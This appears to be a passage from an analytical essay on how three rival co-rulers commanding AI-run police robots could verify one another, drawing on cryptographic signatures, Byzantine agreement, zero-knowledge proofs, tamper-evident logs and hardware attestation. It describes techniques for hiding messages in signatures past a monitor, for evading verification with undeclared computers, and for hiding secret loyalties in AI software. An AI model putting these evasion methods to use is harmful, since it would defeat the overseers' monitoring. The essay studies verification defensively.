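Anderson's chapter retells how Simmons, while working on signatures, found that they could carry hidden messages. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, in trucks that looked the same full or empty. The Soviets would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting the missiles. To show that there were no more than 100, the Americans would let a Soviet sensor in each silo send Moscow a signed yes or no on whether the silo held a missile, without revealing which silo it was.

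A sensor that could hide ten bits in its answer could reveal which of 1,024 silos it was in. Many signature schemes make this possible because they use a random number, so the same message has a vast number of valid signatures. The sensor could try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature matched its silo's number, which would take about a thousand attempts. The Americans would see only a correct answer with a valid signature.

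Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In the two signature schemes he examined, a signed message was about three times as long as the original, and a third of that length was not needed. The hidden message could therefore be as long as the open one. The United States never adopted the plan for the silos, but the same method would work in a depot. Adler's camera could send the agreed count of Brandt's robots every hour and hide in the signature the number of the room where it last heard Brandt's voice.

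Anderson recommends a scheme, such as RSA, that allows only one valid signature for each message, so that the sender can't pass information through the choice of signature. Brandt should probably also insist on a fixed timetable, since a camera could otherwise send information by reporting a little early or late.

States that don't trust one another have built such systems. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes a worldwide network, begun in 1999, that collects evidence of contaminants crossing borders. Each station signs its data as close to the instrument as possible. Several officials must approve the certificate that links a key to a station, and nobody may work alone on a critical part. The network also compares air samples with vibrations in the ground and the sea, so a cheat would have to fool several kinds of instrument at once.

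Some of the member states didn't want to spread encryption technology, so they preferred DSS, a standard that can sign but not encrypt. DSS signatures use a random number and can therefore hide messages in the way Anderson describes. Co-rulers have more to lose from a leaked address, so they would do better to choose a different standard.

The network's members also refused to let the organisation interpret the data, so each draws its own conclusions. Three rulers who copied this arrangement would have to add their AI systems' assessments to the record, so that each could see any false alarm about himself.

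### Three rulers and one liar

The three rulers also have to end up with the same record. Adler might send one file to Brandt and a different one to Costa, and either of them might lie about what he received. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this kind of deception in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Their generals are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general sends an order, the others tell each other what they received, and any general, including the sender, may be a traitor. The loyal generals must all act on the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

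Suppose that instead of giving an order, Adler tells Brandt and Costa every morning how many drones he has. On Monday he truthfully tells both of them 40, but Costa tells Brandt that he heard 90. On Tuesday Adler lies by telling Brandt 40 and Costa 90, and Costa truthfully tells Brandt that he heard 90.

Brandt hears the same thing on both days, so he can't tell them apart. He must write down 40 on Monday, because an honest sender's number has to be recorded, and so he must write down 40 on Tuesday too. On Tuesday Costa hears 90 from Adler and 40 from Brandt, and by the same reasoning he must write down 90. Their records for Tuesday therefore disagree, even though both were honest that day.

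If one of three parties lies, no procedure for exchanging unsigned messages can guarantee that the other two will reach agreement. Lamport and colleagues also show that asking only for approximate agreement doesn't help. Engineers had generally assumed that three computers could cope with one faulty one, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed otherwise.

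The rulers can solve the problem by adding a fourth participant, a recording computer that also receives Adler's number and repeats it to the others. If Costa lies, Brandt has 40 from Adler, 40 from the computer and 90 from Costa, so he goes with the majority. If Adler lies and gives the other three 40, 60 and 90, they repeat these to one another, all hold the same three numbers, and can agree to use the middle one. But if Costa secretly controls the computer, two of the four participants are liars, and reaching agreement despite two liars requires at least seven participants.

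Signatures are a simpler solution. If Adler signs his number, Costa can't claim on Monday to have heard 90, because he can't produce Adler's signature on it. On Tuesday, Costa can produce a signed 90 and Brandt can produce a signed 40, so both have proof that Adler signed two different numbers. If nobody can forge signatures, three rulers are enough to deal with one liar.

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives and that everyone notices when one is missing. Costa runs the networks, so he could stop messages from arriving whenever he liked. If Adler and Brandt can reach each other only through Costa, no procedure can guarantee that they agree. They would need a cable that Costa's people never touch, or a courier.

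If Brandt and Costa lie together, the procedure cannot help Adler, because no other honest ruler is left to agree with him. A shared record protects two honest rulers from a third much better than it protects one ruler from the other two, and Adler may well worry most about the other two joining against him.

### Proof without disclosure

So far the rulers have had to show one another the data itself. Monitoring can reassure a rival, but it can also help him attack, so Brandt would prefer to prove that he is keeping an agreement without showing how. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

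In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to know whether a warhead is genuine, but its owner doesn't want him to learn how it works. They fire neutrons through it and count how many reach a detector on the other side. The count would reveal something about the design, so the owner secretly gives the detector a starting count. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, he starts the detector at 700. The inspector then sees only the total of 1,000, not how many neutrons got through.

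An owner with a fake that lets 400 neutrons through could start its detector at 600. To prevent this, he has to prepare two detectors in advance, and the inspector decides which to use on the suspect warhead and which on one that both sides accept as genuine. An honest owner starts both at 700 and doesn't mind. A cheat who has prepared one at 600 and one at 700 has an even chance of seeing them swapped, and the totals would then be 1,100 and 900. If they repeat the test ten times with fresh detectors, his chance of escaping is 1 in 1,024. (A real measurement would use many detectors and allow for some random variation.)

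According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, such methods confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Both sides therefore need an object they already accept, to compare others with. Brandt might prove in a similar way that all 3,000 police robots run the same software as one that Adler and Costa have tested. But if their test missed a secret loyalty in that software, all 3,000 robots would share it despite the proof.

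*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) asks whether an AI system could prove things about its own work in this way. For example, a system might read an employee's medical records and assess whether he is fit for duty. The employer should be able to check the conclusion without seeing the records. Ideally, the check would also be much faster than redoing the work. But earlier research has found limits on such shortcuts for some kinds of computation, even when secrecy isn't required.

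For Adler, the equivalent would be a daily proof that none of Brandt's orders sends a police robot into Adler's house. That claim is precise and covers a definite set of orders, so a proof is at least conceivable. Whether Brandt is plotting, however, is a matter of judgement. Brandt's system could perhaps prove that it had read his messages and concluded that he was not plotting, but Adler would still have to decide whether its judgement was sound and whether it had read all the messages.

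### Logs and chips

Most recent work on verifying AI concerns states that have agreed to limit it. Two of its tools would be useful to co-rulers.

The first is a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so if Brandt changes an order he gave in March, every later fingerprint changes too. If he sends the latest fingerprint to Adler and Costa every hour, he can rewrite only the entries made since he last sent one without being detected. The fingerprints don't reveal the orders, so Brandt can keep the orders private. If a quarrel in June makes the others demand to see them, he can't alter them first without being detected. Until then, Adler has to trust that the private orders are harmless, but Brandt would have to plan on someone reading them eventually.

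The second tool is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has run. If the rulers have approved one version of the police system, Adler could use attestation to learn within seconds that Brandt had loaded another. It could also show how much computing Brandt had used to train new systems, without showing what he had trained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 such mechanisms, including sensors attached to AI chips to measure how much computing they do. It groups them into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own, in a different way. Within a layer, a regime is only as strong as its performance on the goal it meets least well. If Adler has a 99 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden program on a declared computer but a 10 per cent chance of finding an undeclared computer, Brandt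 will use an undeclared one, and Adler's chance of catching him will be 10 per cent.

Most of this has yet to be built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls research on AI verification "nascent" and warns that some of it will take a long time however many people work on it. It describes limits on the speed of connections between chips as relatively promising, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly. Such limits would help the rulers restrict training, but a police robot may need only its own chip to run a model that has already been trained.

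The older and simpler tools have had more testing. In 1999 Sandia engineers demonstrated data authentication at stations that look for radioactive traces of nuclear tests, including a command to replace a station's keys, according to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*. So there is good evidence that rivals can agree on where a reading came from, but very little that they can verify what an AI system did if its owner tries to hide it.

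### Separating the answer from the secrets

A good log could still reveal too much to Adler. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare every AI training run above a certain size. Laboratories would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed office would compare them with lists of chips. He argues that such a regime needs "filterability". It must be possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest.

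Engineers have built something like this for warheads. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that signs data from monitoring equipment and sends it to the host first. The host can review the data and black out parts before passing it on, and the monitor can still be confident that the rest is authentic. Brandt could use one to black out his guards' timetable in the depot records. Adler would know that the remaining pages were genuine, but he couldn't be sure that Brandt had hidden nothing else.

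Filtering each answer may not be enough, because answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Adler might be allowed one question a day, such as whether any of Brandt's guards were in the northern half of the city last night. If Brandt always sleeps in the same house, ten well-chosen questions of this kind could pick it out from 1,000, just as ten bits could identify a silo. Daley makes the same point about AI laboratories, where a series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He adds that a rival can store the answers and analyse them later with better AI.

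Daley reports that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that nobody has shown this works for a whole verification regime against a state trying to learn more. He calls that broader claim "conjecture" and accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Brandt would face two rivals with state resources, one of whom already runs the networks.

Someone also has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides didn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

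People who dislike an agreement can use the same doubt against it. A country really could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made this easiest and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Adler could do this with any record. If he wants a pretext to move against Brandt, he can always think of a way Brandt might have evaded the cameras.

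### What a signature can't prove

According to Simmons in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, a signature can show whether a message came from its supposed source and whether anyone has altered, repeated or delayed it since. It does not show whether the message is true. Brandt could fill his depot with cardboard robots, and the camera would sign an authentic picture of them. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about computers. A faulty radar can feed bad data into a missile defence system, and their procedure ensures only that every processor uses the same data.

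They recommend several separate radars. The rulers could likewise combine the camera with the depot's electricity use and the weight of the trucks that leave it. This makes lying harder, because Brandt would need decoys that look right, draw the right current and weigh the right amount, and at some point using real robots would be easier. Combining measurements works much better for checking robots than for checking motives.

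The record also omits whatever nobody sends to it. Brandt could give orders on paper or keep fifty unlisted robots. Careful authentication might make these omissions more dangerous, because Adler could come to assume the record is complete.

Adler would at least notice if a camera stopped reporting, but he would have to decide what that meant. Suppose the connection fails by accident on one day in fifty, and Brandt would certainly cut it on the day of a coup. If Adler starts the day thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a coup, that chance rises to about 5 per cent when the camera goes silent. If the equipment fails only one day in 1,000, it rises to 50 per cent, well above the limit of one third in the simple game. More reliable equipment therefore makes an accidental failure, such as a power cut, more alarming. The rulers could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance that a silent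 camera entitles the others to send someone to look, as long as they have time to wait for him.

Signature schemes can be broken. In the week after Simmons presented his paper on subliminal channels, another mathematician broke one of the two schemes it used. The rulers would depend on a scheme that Costa's specialists had good reason to attack with their AI systems, and the specialists would be unlikely to disclose it if they succeeded.

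### Who holds the keys?

Whoever repairs the cameras, updates the software and replaces old keys needs access that could also let him cheat. The usual safeguard is to require several people to act together. Anderson's chapter explains one way to do this with geometry. The access code is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each person knows a different point on the line. Two people can draw the line and find the code, but one person can't, because countless lines pass through his point.

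If any two of the three rulers can open the recorder, Brandt and Costa can open it without Adler. If opening it requires all three, any one of them can block a repair, perhaps when the record is about to show something he wants to hide.

Simmons and Meadows describe another difficulty in *The Role of Trust in Information Integrity Protocols*. If Brandt trusts Costa enough to hand over his share of the code, Costa can open a recorder that needs two shares by himself, and Costa and Adler can open one that needs three without Brandt. Trust between participants can weaken this kind of control but never strengthen it. The recorder is meant to make the rulers less suspicious of one another, but it is safest while they remain suspicious enough to guard their own shares.

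The rulers could put the same kind of lock on their forces. A police robot might refuse to arrest a ruler unless two of the three had signed the order. American nuclear weapons have similar safeguards, since they require codes and nobody may approach one alone. Such a lock could stop an attack, which a record can only describe. Chaum's design also requires anyone who wants to abuse his control of the vault to give advance notice. Requiring a day's notice before any change to the robots' rules would give the other rulers time to object or to hide.

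Such locks depend on the people who operate them. The former missile officer Bruce Blair said that the US Strategic Air Command resisted codes for its Minuteman missiles and kept the codes set to eight zeros until 1977, while misleading a series of presidents and defence secretaries. Anderson notes that others dispute what those zeros controlled. But if Blair was right, the officers defeated the lock for years without breaking any cryptography. Brandt's engineers could do much the same with the police robots, and the robots would still report that the lock was in place.

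Even a reliable lock covers only the forces that the rulers have put behind it, and a reliable record can't enforce anything by itself. Daley observes that verification can't create an interest in restraint where none exists. His treaty has to specify the consequences of a violation, such as more inspections or a loss of trade, and some other country has to be able to impose them. Brandt and Costa can punish Adler only while their own forces can still hurt him. If he has grown strong enough to remove them both, he can order it while being recorded, with no need to forge a message or cut a cable.
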